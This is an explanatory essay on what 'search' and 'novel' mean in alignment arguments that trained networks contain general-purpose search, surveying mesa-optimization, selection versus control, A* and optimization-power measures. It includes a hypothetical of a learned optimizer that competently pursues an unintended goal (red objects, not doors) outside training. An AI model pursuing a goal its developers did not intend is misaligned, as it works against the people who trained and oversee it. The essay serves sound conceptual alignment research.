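# What counts as search and what counts as novelty in claims about trained networks

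## The argument and the two words it depends on

The generalization argument is an inference from the behavior of trained neural networks to what happens inside them. Some networks solve a wide range of problems that never appeared in their training. According to the argument, stored answers and fixed rules could not cover such problems, so these networks must contain a general-purpose search, a process that works out a solution to whatever problem comes in. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, use the argument to predict what more capable systems will be like inside. How much the argument establishes depends on what "search" and "new" mean. On some meanings the conclusion is close to true by definition, and on others it is a bold claim about how the networks work that could turn out false.

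### Training, and four ways to solve a maze

A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers choose the layout of the calculation, a score for its outputs and a procedure for adjusting the weights. The procedure is usually gradient descent, which shifts each weight slightly in the direction that improves the score on a batch of examples. Training repeats that step many times and produces a set of weights, but no description of the method they carry out. *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to AI risk from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes an interview in which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton compared the developers' role to designing the principle of evolution. He said that people designed the learning algorithm, but that when it interacts with data it produces networks whose workings they don't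 really understand.

A forward pass is one run of the trained network from input to output, with its weights fixed. A language model makes one pass for each word or piece of a word it writes, so it can also compare alternatives in the text it writes. Reasoning models do this routinely. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, they generate and compare several outcomes before choosing an answer. A model can therefore solve a new problem by comparing written drafts without also searching within each forward pass, whereas the generalization argument is about what the network itself contains.

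The examples come from a training distribution, which sets the probability that each possible example appears in training. For a maze-solving network, it might make every maze on a small grid equally likely. In the maze below, room 1 is the start, room 9 is the exit, and a line marks an open door.

```
1 - 2 - 3
|
4 - 5 - 6
|
7 - 8 - 9
```

A lookup table is a stored list of problems with their answers. Its entry for this maze would be "south, south, east, east". A nine-room grid has only 192 mazes without loops or sealed-off rooms, so a table could hold them all, but a 25-room grid has 557,568,000.

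A heuristic is a rule that maps features of a problem to an answer, or to part of one, and works only on some kinds of problem. "Go south if there is a door, otherwise go east" solves the maze above. Now wall up the door between rooms 7 and 8 and open one between 6 and 9. The same rule leads to room 7 and gets stuck there. (Planning researchers use the word differently, for a score that guides a search. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) the search always takes up next the state with the lowest heuristic value.)

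A direct algorithm computes the answer without trying alternatives. One such algorithm for mazes closes every room that has only one open door, except the start and the exit, and repeats this until no such room remains. It closes rooms 3 and 6 first, then 2 and 5. The remaining rooms, 1-4-7-8-9, form the route, and the algorithm never proposed a route and rejected it.

A search begins with the routes 1-2 and 1-4 and extends them to 1-2-3, 1-4-5 and 1-4-7. Route 1-2-3 is a dead end, so the search drops it. It extends the other two to 1-4-5-6, which is also a dead end, and 1-4-7-8, which reaches the exit one step later. Each of these partial routes is a candidate, a possible answer that the process represents and may reject.

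Filling dead ends and searching both solve loop-free mazes of any size, including the altered one, so a tester who sees only the answers cannot tell which method produced them.

### The premises and where they come from

Written out, the generalization argument has four premises:

1. The network solves problems from a broad range.
2. Many of those problems are new to it.
3. A lookup table or a collection of heuristics gives correct answers only to problems like the ones that shaped it.
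4. A process that gives correct answers to new problems across a broad range is a general-purpose search.

Conclusion: the network contains a general-purpose search.

Test results can support the first two premises, given some standard for "new". The third is an empirical claim about how far rules generalize, and nobody has a general theory of that. The fourth is unobjectionable as a definition, but the maze above is a counterexample to it as a claim about mechanism, because a direct algorithm does the same job there.

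An early version of the idea appears in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the term mesa-optimizer for a trained model that itself runs an optimization process. The paper illustrates the term by comparing training to evolution. Plants only carry out heuristics that evolution selected beforehand, but human brains also run goal-directed optimization, which lets humans do things that are completely novel from the standpoint of evolution, such as building computers. Hubinger and colleagues meant the comparison as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, and did not expect it to hold up under intense scrutiny.

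They also gave a reason to expect the same of networks. Training has to find rules that hold whatever problem turns up, whereas a search inside the network only has to find a good action for the problem at hand. Their toy model puts this in numbers. Training can apply P bits of optimization power, a measure of how narrowly a process picks out good results from all the possible ones. The environment consists of N situations, each of which calls for a completely different policy. Finding a network that adds x bits of its own search in every situation costs f(x) bits, and the rest of the budget goes into tuning, split N ways. Each situation then gets a total of

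(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits, and the model assumes that training picks the x that makes this largest. Suppose, for illustration, that P is 1,000 and that a search worth 20 bits costs 400 bits to find. With 10 situations, tuning alone gives each of them 100 bits, and the network with a search gets 80. With 100 situations the figures are 10 and 26, and the search wins.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the situations have nothing in common. A rule tuned on one maze often helps in the next, and to that extent the tuning does not have to be split N ways and search has less of an advantage. Hubinger and colleagues granted that the model makes many questionable simplifying assumptions, and they claimed only a tendency toward search in diverse environments, which is much weaker than the "must" of the generalization argument.

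In *What's General-Purpose Search*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, John Wentworth listed jobs that an acquaintance had handled over a couple of years, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and setting a website's moderation policies. The acquaintance had done most of them only once, and decently, so he cannot have needed a new set of heuristics for each. Wentworth defined general-purpose search as a process that takes any problem from a fairly broad class and returns a plan that solves it. He expected training on a wide variety of problems to produce such a process in networks, provided that the architecture can express it.

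The clearest statement of the premise about new problems is Thane Ruthenis's comment under Wentworth's post. Ruthenis pointed out that agents in the real world frequently face circumstances unlike any they have met before, for which they could not have memorized correct responses "or even near-correct responses". Where failure is fatal, this puts direct pressure on them to become general, in addition to any bias toward simple solutions. Ruthenis saw the same pressure in machine learning, where developers avoid repeating training examples, and suspected that human intelligence came from selection for thriving in whole environments that were new. Wentworth replied that the point was very important and that the post had missed it.

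The argument depends heavily on the words "near-correct". An agent that never met a circumstance cannot have stored an answer to that exact circumstance, but it may have stored a rule that works well there. For example, the heuristic "go south, otherwise east" solves many mazes that its inventor never saw. The same problem arises even if no training example is repeated, since a new maze can differ from an earlier one by a single door.

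Some claims that resemble the generalization argument concern only behavior. *Misalignment and Catastrophe* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) argues that hard scientific work involves novel and diverse obstacles, and that an AI able to overcome them will be well described as acting to achieve an outcome. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* likewise links success on long tasks to what its title calls wanting "in the behaviorist sense", which means robustly pursuing some target, perhaps not the one in training. Both claims could be true of a system that never compares two candidates. MIRI comes closer to the generalization argument by claiming that reliable success on complex, long tasks requires the mental machinery to strategize, adapt and anticipate obstacles, but this claim does not specify whether any of that machinery is search.

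### The compression argument is a different argument

Hubinger and colleagues, and later Wentworth, also argued for internal search from simplicity. Training favors networks with short descriptions, and an instruction to search for a good policy can be much shorter than the policy written out in full. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, a list of every turn through one long, complicated maze is much longer than a program that finds a path through any maze. If the pressure toward short descriptions is strong enough, training on that single maze could produce a network that solves all mazes. This compression argument doesn't depend on a network solving new problems. It is a prediction about what training will produce, whereas the generalization argument is an inference from what a network has already done to what it contains.

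Ivan Vendrov disputed the compression argument in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022), two days before Wentworth's post appeared. A human programmer, he argued, roughly wants the shortest program that solves a problem exactly, and with unlimited computation that program is usually some explicit search. Deep learning selects weights that give the best approximate solution within fixed limits on computation and memory, which he illustrated with at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiply-adds per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Under those limits, search uses computation and memory that could have gone into running a better policy, and gradient descent does not favor short descriptions nearly strongly enough to make up for it. Vendrov made an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes, where search needs little or no extra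 computation or memory. After reading Wentworth's post, he moved substantially toward expecting something like A*, a standard path-finding search, inside networks, because general methods for generating heuristics exist. He still held that the compression argument was wrong for current machine learning. His objection does not affect the four premises, since none of them involves description length, but a search that explains a network's success has to fit within the same limits.

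### Two senses of each word

In the narrow sense, "search" means candidate search, a process that represents several candidates, evaluates them and returns one it rates highly. Abram Demski called this selection in *Selection vs Control* (2019) and distinguished it from control. A heat-seeking missile is an example of control: it steers by feedback and only ever takes one path. In the broad sense, "search" means Wentworth's general-purpose search, which is defined by its inputs and outputs.

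A problem is "novel" in the weak sense if it was absent from the training examples. It is novel in the strong sense if no stored answer or learned rule, alone or combined with others, would get near the solution. Many cases fall between the two, such as the test problems in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, which are harder and have more objects than the training problems but belong to the same domain. Barnett and Gillen describe an informal scale that runs from copying training data, through Go strategies nobody had seen, to inventing special relativity from scratch.

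| | Weak sense of "novel": not among the training examples | Strong sense of "novel": beyond any stored answer or rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad sense of "search"**: problem in, plan out, across a broad class | Nearly trivial. Any network that does well on unseen problems from a broad class qualifies. | The conclusion still follows almost by definition. The open question is whether any network solves such problems. |
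| **Narrow sense of "search"**: compares candidates | Does not follow. Heuristics and direct algorithms also solve unseen problems. | A strong empirical claim: networks that get past the reach of their rules do it by comparing candidates. Direct algorithms remain a rival explanation. |

People go wrong when they collect evidence for the top left cell but draw the conclusion in the bottom right. A high score on unseen test problems is evidence for the top left cell. The claim that a network weighs plans against a goal belongs in the bottom right, and it needs evidence about how the network arrives at its answers.

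### What depends on the answer

A search over candidates has to rate them by some criterion, and inside a network that criterion would work as a goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red, so reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent that searches for routes to red things will competently go to the wrong place. Anyone who could identify the goal by inspecting the network beforehand could predict this.

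Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes to find the search process inside a network, find the network's internal concept for what people want it to pursue, and aim the search at that concept. The proposal assumes that the network's search is retargetable, meaning that it will pursue a different goal when given one, with the rest of the machinery unchanged. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted this in the comments. He wrote that a model that can do 10^15 operations cannot compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then the result would depend mostly on which plans it came up with in the first place, and a new goal would not necessarily change those. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose specialized heuristics for winning would be useless to a player who wanted to keep as many pawns as possible.

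Wentworth answered that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance helps with any start and exit. He also argued that a search benefits from calling itself on subproblems, which requires it to accept new goals. Shah came to find such a design plausible, though he still expected search to play a minor part in systems closely tuned to what they were trained on. The proposal would not work on every network that meets Wentworth's broad definition of search. That definition guarantees that a different input problem produces a different plan, but replacing a goal from the inside requires some part of the network to hold that goal.

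## Choosing a definition of search by mechanism

The narrowest definition in use requires a stored goal of that kind. Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective, and if it represents that objective explicitly. What the system achieves is irrelevant. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching and the cap itself runs no search algorithm. Most image classifiers aren't optimizers either. Training optimized them to make few errors, but they do not in general optimize anything themselves.

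Their example of a network that does qualify is TreeQN, an agent whose designers built a tree search into the network. It predicts which states different actions would lead to and uses these predictions to work out how good each action is. They suggest that a sufficiently flexible network might learn a similar algorithm without anyone building it in.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" also separates the objective a system actually uses from its "behavioral objective", which an observer would infer from its behavior. Any object has a behavioral objective, including a bottle cap, which perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

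### Selection, control and counting candidates

Abram Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* partly in response to this definition. He calls candidate search "selection". A selection process can construct any element of the search space, trying one element does not change the quality of the others, and only the final output matters. A controller's alternatives are only actions it might have taken, and every decision matters because it changes which options come later.

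A chess program is both a controller and a search process. It is a controller because each move changes the game, and it searches because it examines many alternatives before choosing a move. Demski remarked that the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it.

Demski tried several sharper ways to distinguish selection from control and found counterexamples. Defining selection as a process that gets perfect feedback on any option fails because a game-tree search can only estimate how good a move is, and a thermostat with a perfect temperature reading is still a controller. Defining it as an offline process, where only the end result matters, fails because evolution is a clear case of selection and looks more like an online process. Demski left the two notions as clusters of examples without a formal definition, and admitted to still being somewhat confused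 about them.

Ivan Vendrov adopted the idea in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*. He defined search as a process that evaluates a number of candidates before returning the best one, and he called a process more search-like the more candidates it considers. His definition does not mention a stored objective, which matters because a system can store an objective without searching. Vendrov's example is a thermostat that decides what to do next by subtracting the current temperature from the desired one. It represents the outcome it steers toward but considers no alternatives.

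In *Deliberation Everywhere*, Oliver Sourbut uses the word "deliberation" and splits a decision into proposing candidates, promoting or demoting them by some criterion, and acting on the result. He calls a process that only ever has one proposal a reaction. His definition of deliberation covers a parliament, where the proposals are to pass a motion or not, debate promotes one or the other, and a vote decides. It also covers climbing plants, which send out shoots in several directions, test them for support and light, and grow in the directions that test well, whereas Demski had grouped plants in general with thermostats.

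### Why Wentworth rejects "enumerate and evaluate"

John Wentworth wrote *What's General-Purpose Search* after finding that people who doubted one of his proposals pictured search as "babble and prune", his term for generating candidate solutions, throwing out the unpromising ones and repeating. The doubters were right that this is usually very inefficient, and concluded that training would not produce it. Wentworth replied that neither people nor good algorithms search this way.

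His example of an algorithm is A*, which we can trace on the nine-room maze, this time starting in room 4 with the exit in room 9.

```
1 - 2 - 3
|
4 - 5 - 6
|
7 - 8 - 9
```

A* keeps a list of partial routes. For each one, it adds the number of steps taken so far to an estimate of the steps remaining, and it always extends the route with the lowest total. The estimate is the number of steps that would remain if the maze had no walls. Rooms 1, 5 and 7 are each one step from the start. Without walls, room 1 would be four steps from the exit and rooms 5 and 7 would be two, so the totals are 5, 3 and 3. A* extends the routes through rooms 5 and 7. The first ends at room 6, the other reaches the exit at a total of 3, and A* never evaluates rooms 2 and 3.

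It never compared one complete route with another. Wentworth makes the same point about driving from Los Angeles to Seattle. A path-finding program solves subproblems, such as how to get from Los Angeles to Sacramento or Portland, and uses estimates to decide which to work on. It does not list complete routes to Seattle and evaluate them.

Human planning resembles babble and prune even less than A* does, because people mostly think about constraints. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store may know of a dozen stores in different places but have very little free time. Location is then a loose constraint, while time is a tight one that rules out most plans. The planner considers time first, leaves location for later, and ignores details such as the exact route or the space in the trunk.

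Wentworth calls the underlying method problem relaxation, and it has four steps:

1. Start with a problem that has many constraints. The trip needs enough time, a store within reach, enough gas in the car and a way to keep the frozen food from melting.
2. Ignore most of the constraints. Here the planner keeps only the need for enough time.
3. Solve the easier problem, by picking a free slot in the calendar.
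4. Use that solution to guide work on the full problem. The planner brings back the other constraints, looks for a store near whatever comes before or after the slot, and notices that frozen food has to go straight home, which favors a slot at the end of the day.

The same steps produce the estimate in A*. The constraints are the walls, the relaxed problem is the maze without them, and the estimate is the length of the shortest route through it. Putting the walls back can't shorten that route, so the estimate is never too high, which guarantees that A* returns a shortest route.

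Relaxation is important to Wentworth's case because it produces new heuristics. In a comment on the post, Leon Lang explained that a heuristic takes in a problem and returns a solution or an easier problem, whereas relaxation takes in a problem and returns a heuristic. A system that can relax problems does not need a stored heuristic for every kind of problem it meets.

Lang also doubted that candidates had disappeared. Chess players sometimes list possible moves and evaluate them, and a website that shows which stores are open must go through a database to find them. Wentworth answered that babbling scales extremely badly with the number of dimensions of a problem, but is fine once the problem has been reduced to a small one. If a plan consists of six choices with ten options each, there are a million complete plans, but someone who can settle the choices one at a time looks at only 60 options.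 Wentworth's kind of search therefore still contains small searches over candidates (time slots and stores), which anyone looking only for complete plans would miss.

### A definition by input and output

Wentworth's definition requires only a process that takes in problems or goals from a fairly broad range and returns plans that work. Subproblems, constraints and relaxation can make such a process efficient, but it can qualify as search without them. It also doesn't have to evaluate candidates, which is what search consists of for Vendrov. In Wentworth's account, an observer evaluates the consequences of the finished plan to check whether the search works.

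This makes it only partly a definition by mechanism. It requires the system to accept a goal and produce a plan, which is more than a score on a test, but it doesn't specify how the system gets from one to the other. The commenter TurnTrout suggested the name "general-purpose planning" for this reason. Wentworth kept "search" because he wanted readers to think of A* and related algorithms, and TurnTrout was left unsure what the post's argument was.

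Retargetability follows from the definition, because a process that accepts many goals can be given a different one. In the maze, moving the exit to room 3 changes the totals to 3 for room 1, 3 for room 5 and 5 for room 7, and the same program returns 4-1-2-3. The recursion that Wentworth relies on also requires that the goal can be changed. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle by way of Sacramento, a program can call itself with Sacramento as the destination only if the destination is an input and not a fixed part of the code.

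However, retargetability is weak evidence that a system compares candidates, because systems that don't compare them can also be retargeted. Turning a thermostat's dial changes its target temperature and leaves the rest of the machinery the same. The direct algorithm that closes dead ends in a maze also works for any start and exit.

### Seven cases under five definitions

The table below includes Gauss-Jordan elimination and AlphaZero. Gauss-Jordan elimination solves a system of linear equations by combining them until each contains a single unknown. Given x + y = 5 and x − y = 1, it subtracts the second from the first to get 2y = 4, so y is 2 and x is 3. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that plays chess, shogi and Go. Its policy network assigns a probability to each move in a board position, and the full program uses these probabilities to guide a tree search.

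The columns give the definitions of Hubinger and colleagues, Demski, Vendrov, Sourbut and Wentworth, in that order. Italics mark verdicts that the writers stated, either on the case or on the class of cases it belongs to. The other verdicts follow from the wording of the definition.

| | Looks for high scores on a stored objective | Selection | Evaluates a number of candidates | Proposes and promotes | Problem in, plan out |
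|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lookup table** | No | No | No | No | *No*, if it covers few problems |
| **Thermostat** | No | *No* | *No* | *No* | No, too narrow |
| **Gauss-Jordan elimination** | No | No | *No* | *No* | Yes, if linear equations are a broad enough class |
| **Gradient descent** | *Yes* | *Yes* | *Yes* | *No* | *Yes* |
| **A\*** | *Yes* | Yes | *Yes* | Yes | *Yes* |
| **AlphaZero's policy network alone** | Depends on what is inside | Depends on what is inside | *Probably not* | *Yes, in a very basic way* | Doubtful: the position varies, the goal does not |
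| **Person planning a shopping trip** | Probably | Partly | *Barely* | Yes | *Yes* |

Only A* clearly counts as search under all five definitions. Two sensible definitions can disagree widely about a case like the shopping trip. It is Wentworth's main example of search, but Vendrov estimated that human problem solvers directly evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities and rely on abstractions and analogies for the rest, which he called "not very search-like".

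Sourbut, Demski and Vendrov classify gradient descent differently because they look at different stretches of it. Sourbut considers a single step. Calculating the gradient yields exactly one proposed change to the weights, and the algorithm applies it without comparing it to anything, so the step is a reaction. Many steps in a row make a controller. A version that tries out several step sizes would deliberate a little. Demski and Vendrov consider the whole run, in which the algorithm scores one setting of the weights after another. Vendrov would not call five steps in a space of a billion weights very search-like, because the starting point and the error signal would determine nearly all of the result. Wentworth also counts gradient descent as search, but his reason is that it accepts a very broad class of objectives. He thinks that almost none of its work comes from evaluating consequences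 directly.

The same disagreement arose in the comments on *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive*, a post that distinguishes behavior guided by predictions of how to achieve an outcome from behavior selected by some process because it achieves the outcome. The post lists gradient descent on Atari games as selective. One commenter objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, no acceptance or rejection and no competition. Another replied that it can loosely be seen as choosing among all the small steps available, with the local gradient as the criterion. The post's "selective" differs from Demski's "selection". The post classes a tree search that plays Connect Four as predictive, while in Demski's terms a tree search is a standard case of selection.

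### The dispute over elimination

In a comment under his own post, Vendrov objected that Wentworth's description of search covers every optimization process, including Gauss-Jordan elimination. He wrote that it would be strange to call Gauss-Jordan elimination a search algorithm, because it computes the best solution without evaluating any possibilities. Wentworth did not try to exclude it. He said that he uses "search" and a narrow notion of "optimization" as approximate synonyms, and that this narrow notion is the one relevant to the arguments for mesa-optimization. Vendrov decided to use Demski's term "selection" from then on.

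The change of vocabulary ended the exchange but did not settle what the arguments about mesa-optimization require. The definition from Hubinger and colleagues does not fit elimination, which neither goes through a space of candidates nor scores them. But Vendrov thought that Evan Hubinger, in another essay, was using "search" in a broader sense close to Wentworth's. Readers of this literature therefore cannot assume that "search" has the narrow meaning, even in Hubinger's writing.

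In the comments on Wentworth's post, Sourbut raised the similar case of fitting a line to data by inverting a matrix, which gives the best fit by formula. He called the inversion a powerful heuristic and not search. In the terms used here, it is a direct algorithm. Sourbut credits Peter Barnett and Ian McKenzie with the name "God-level heuristic" for methods with such a solid mathematical justification. The deliberation happens in the person who decides to use the inversion, who notices the relevant features of the problem, recalls the method, judges that it will work and then applies it.

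A practiced person gets this right with a single proposal. Sourbut still counts it as deliberation, because the person might have recalled a different method, or might have judged that this problem had too many dimensions for inversion to be practical. Watching the system solve one problem is therefore not enough to tell deliberation from a reaction, since both may involve one proposal. The difference only appears on a problem where the first proposal is bad.

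### Lookup tables, and how broad is broad

Another commenter on Vendrov's post complained that Wentworth's description seemed to include lookup tables and "literally every way to solve problems". Wentworth replied that the description excludes methods specific to a small number of problems, because search is about general problem solving.

This excludes small tables because of the range of problems they cover, not how they work. The table for nine-room mazes had 192 entries, for one start and one exit. A table for every possible pair of start and exit rooms needs 72 times as many, or 13,824. It returns a correct plan for any maze of that size and any goal, and changing the goal only means looking up a different row. It's unclear whether 13,824 problems is a small number, since Wentworth gave no threshold. For 25 rooms, the table would need about 335 billion entries. Lookup tables are ruled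 out for very broad classes of problems because they would need more memory than anyone could provide, and this has to be argued separately for each class.

### AlphaZero's policy network

The policy network caused the most confusion, including for Vendrov himself. He contrasted AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, which very likely does not evaluate many possibilities before it acts, with the full AlphaZero, which considers tens of thousands of positions before each move. He was unsure about AlphaZero's network alone. He expected that it does not search, but it was trained to imitate the results of a search, so it might go wrong in unfamiliar situations in the same ways a search would.

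A commenter answered that the policy network definitely performs search and was probably the clearest case among the systems then available. The commenter then suspected that the two of them meant different things, and added that if search means literally going through solutions, its absence from trained models is not very interesting for alignment. Vendrov agreed that the dispute was probably about definitions. He wrote that by search he meant behaving as if iterating over solutions, especially outside the training distribution, rather than literally iterating over them.

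That is a large change, because the definition in his post is about what a process does internally and the restated version is about behavior. A network could satisfy the restated version without ever representing two candidates. The change also weakens the post's argument that evaluating candidates takes computation and memory, since behaving as if one had evaluated them need not take the same amount.

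Playing strength does not settle the question either. A commenter in the discussion *Is AlphaZero any good without the tree search?* rated the network of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for Go, at or close to professional level. A network could reach that level by comparing lines of play internally or by applying very good learned rules for judging positions.

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, written at the AI company Conjecture, offers better terms for the difference between the network and the full program. A direct optimizer works out the answer to each problem as it arises, as a tree search does. An amortized optimizer uses many solved problems to learn a function from problem to answer, so the computation spent on learning serves all later uses. With unlimited computation, a tree search finds the best move, whereas an amortized system gives only the best guess its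 training data support. Strong game programs combine the two, using the learned function to start the search in a good place and to avoid following every line to the end. People also combine them, acting from habit in familiar tasks and planning when something is new and important enough.

On this account the policy network is amortized. But that label describes how training produced the network and how the program uses it, so a direct optimizer could still have formed inside. The post treats this as the question of mesa-optimization, and describes such an optimizer as unlikely to form easily in a network that runs a fixed number of steps and cannot branch.

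Sourbut's framework has a much weaker requirement for search, and the network meets it. The proposals are the available moves, which the designers listed in advance. The network rates them and a fixed rule picks one. Sourbut describes game-playing and other agents that choose from a list of actions this way, and adds that one could say the same of a classifier that settles on a single category. A language model also rates every possible next word before the program picks one. If this is enough for search, then nearly every network that chooses from a list contains it, and the generalization argument isn't needed to show that. Sourbut thought it unclear whether any current system had *learned* to deliberate, rather than having the structure built in by its designers.

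### Breaking search into substeps

A different approach is to define search by its parts. One researcher, hoping for a definition tight enough to guide the hunt for search inside networks, compared babble and prune with gradient descent and binary search. Babble and prune generates options at random and uses the best of them to focus the next round. Gradient descent keeps a single option and modifies it. Binary search begins with all the options and discards half at every step. The three have different starting points, different intermediate stages and different ways of updating, and the researcher drew up a list of ten substeps from which such methods can be built:

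- generating: coming up with new options
- eliminating: removing options from consideration
- evaluating: giving options scores
- comparing: ranking options without scores
- modifying: changing some properties of an option
- merging: replacing several options with fewer that keep their properties
- splitting: the reverse of merging
- thinking: keeping the same options but considering the input in a different way
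- rearranging: regrouping or reordering the options
- selecting: restricting later steps to some of the options, which includes the final choice

The options can be actions, final outcomes, points along the way, or groups of these. A definition that covers everything on the list is roughly "a process that forms initial sets of options, repeatedly turns them into new sets, and stops when it chooses a single action." The researcher judged this definition useless because it is far too broad to tell anyone what to look for in a network.

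Under the broad definition, the maze algorithm that closes dead ends is a search, much like binary search, because it starts with all the rooms, repeatedly eliminates some and stops when one route is left. Yet this algorithm was the example of a method that solves mazes without proposing any routes. One could reply that closing a room rejects every route through it, but then "candidate" would include routes the process never represents.

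The list also allows several descriptions of the same computation. Merging two options, for instance, has the same result as modifying one and eliminating the other. The researcher suggested looking for individual substeps instead, since "evaluating" is easier to define than "search". Finding one substep would not show that a network searches, since a thermostat evaluates the temperature and a policy network rates moves. The evidence is much stronger when the same computation represents alternatives, evaluates them and drops some because of that evaluation.

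### Which definition to use

Someone who wants to know what a system can do has little reason to use a definition other than Wentworth's. They can check whether a system meets it by giving the system varied problems and goals and examining the plans it returns. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether the system finds those plans by elimination or by comparing candidates. The same test shows whether the system accepts new goals as inputs. Anyone who claims that a system meets the definition should name the class of problems, because whether it qualifies depends mostly on how "fairly broad" is interpreted.

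The definition from Hubinger and colleagues is the most informative for predicting what a network will pursue in unfamiliar situations, because an objective that the network stores and uses would keep guiding its choices there. It is also the hardest to verify, and failing to meet it does not show that a network is safe. Hubinger and colleagues said that their real worry is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. Demski pointed out that a definition that excludes control leaves out things like plants, which pursue complicated goals in complicated environments without any apparent stored target. Demski thought a powerful controller of this kind could be severely misaligned, though it would not become so by explicitly planning to betray its overseers.

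Vendrov's original count of candidates suits questions about what can fit into a network, since each evaluation takes computation. Sourbut's scheme is more useful for explaining where good performance comes from. He notes that gradient descent can match natural selection without comparing candidates, because its proposals are so much better than random mutations. A network that solves new problems may likewise rely on excellent first guesses instead of a long comparison.

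The generalization argument needs candidate search, because its conclusion is nearly trivial on Wentworth's definition. Requiring a stored objective would be too strict, because solving new problems does not show where the goal is. Candidates should include partial plans and solutions to subproblems, so that A* and the shopper still count as searching. They should not include a list of outputs that the designers fixed in advance, because then every classifier would count too. Anyone claiming that a network searches must also specify whether the comparison happens within one forward pass or across the text the model writes, because one step of a process can be classified differently from a thousand steps, as in the gradient descent example.

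## Measuring search by its results: optimization power

Anyone who applies a definition by mechanism has to find out what happens inside the system, which is hard with a trained network. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) that looks only at the outcome. It requires a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes, and a measure over outcomes, which gives each one a weight. The optimization power of an outcome x, in bits, is

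OP(x) = −log₂ (weight of the outcomes that rank at least as high as x / weight of all outcomes)

A cart passes ten forks, turning left or right at each, and ends up in one of 1,024 rooms. Someone has ranked the rooms from best to worst, and they all have equal weight. The best room scores 10 bits, because only 1 room in 1,024 is at least as good. The eighth-best room scores 7 bits, because 8 out of 1,024 is 1 in 128. The worst room scores 0. Each further bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. Even a cart that turns at random averages about 1.4 bits.

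Yudkowsky did not equate a number of bits in one domain with intelligence, which he defined as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

### Choices behind the number

The weights are meant to reflect how likely each outcome would be without any optimization. Equal weights are correct only if an unsteered cart is equally likely to turn left or right, but the floor might slope and make one direction more likely. The table shows the score of a cart that makes ten left turns and ends in the leftmost room.

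| Rank of the leftmost room | What an unsteered cart does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Turns at random | 10 bits |
| Eighth best | Turns at random | 7 bits |
| Worst | Turns at random | 0 bits |
| Best | Turns left three times in four | 4.2 bits |
| Best | Turns right three times in four | 20 bits |
| Best | Always turns left | 0 bits |

The cart does the same thing in every row. In the fourth row, the chance of ten left turns is (3/4)^10, or about 5.6%, and in the fifth it is (1/4)^10, or less than one in a million.

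Measured optimization power also depends on which outcomes count as possible. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gave the example of a program that must print a whole number, the lower the better, so it prints 0. This scores 33 bits if the printer has room for ten digits and 66 bits if it has room for twenty, although the task is no harder.

The ordering is the easiest of these choices to abuse. If someone tosses a coin 30 times and then declares that the resulting string was the one they wanted, the result scores 30 bits. Yudkowsky guards against this by requiring that talk of an optimizer shorten the description of what happened. In this case it doesn't, because naming the target string takes 30 bits, as many as listing the tosses. The results of a coin that always lands heads can be described briefly, but "it always lands heads" is a simpler description than "it wants to land heads".

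MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, likewise judge a supposed goal by how well it predicts behavior. If a mouse starts between two squares, one of which holds cheese, its behavior is directed at the cheese to the extent that the hypothesis "it is trying to get the cheese" predicts where it goes. Their measure can use one known utility function, which assigns every outcome a number for how good it is, or a class of candidate functions, which helps when nobody knows the ordering of outcomes in advance.

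Yudkowsky also took a high score as strong evidence that some optimizer was at work. A commenter objected that this resembles a known fallacy about p-values. Suppose any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would produce an outcome at least that good only once in 1,024 tries.

### Armstrong's objections

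In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), Armstrong objected that the measure captures how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI's solution might be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and he wrote that such an AI is "not one to fear". Some commenters thought the measure should work this way. If half of all solutions are already 99% as good as the best, one bit of optimization is enough to reach that level and another hundred bits add almost nothing, but the small gain is due to the problem rather than a flaw in the measure.

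A more technical difficulty is that the scores for gambles don't reflect how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes with utilities from 0 to 7. The best scores 3 bits, the second best 2 and the fourth best 1. An even gamble between the best and the fourth best averages 2 bits, the same as getting the second best for certain. If the utility of the best outcome rises to ten trillion, the gamble becomes far better than the second-best outcome, but the scores stay the same because the ranking hasn't changed.

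Armstrong's most fundamental objection is that calculating the baseline requires deciding which differences between outcomes to ignore. An outcome is a state of the whole world, including whether the optimizer exists. To work out how likely room 5 would have been without the steering system, we have to treat "room 5, with a steering system on the cart" and "room 5, without one" as the same outcome. Choosing which differences to ignore is hard when the system has large effects on the world.

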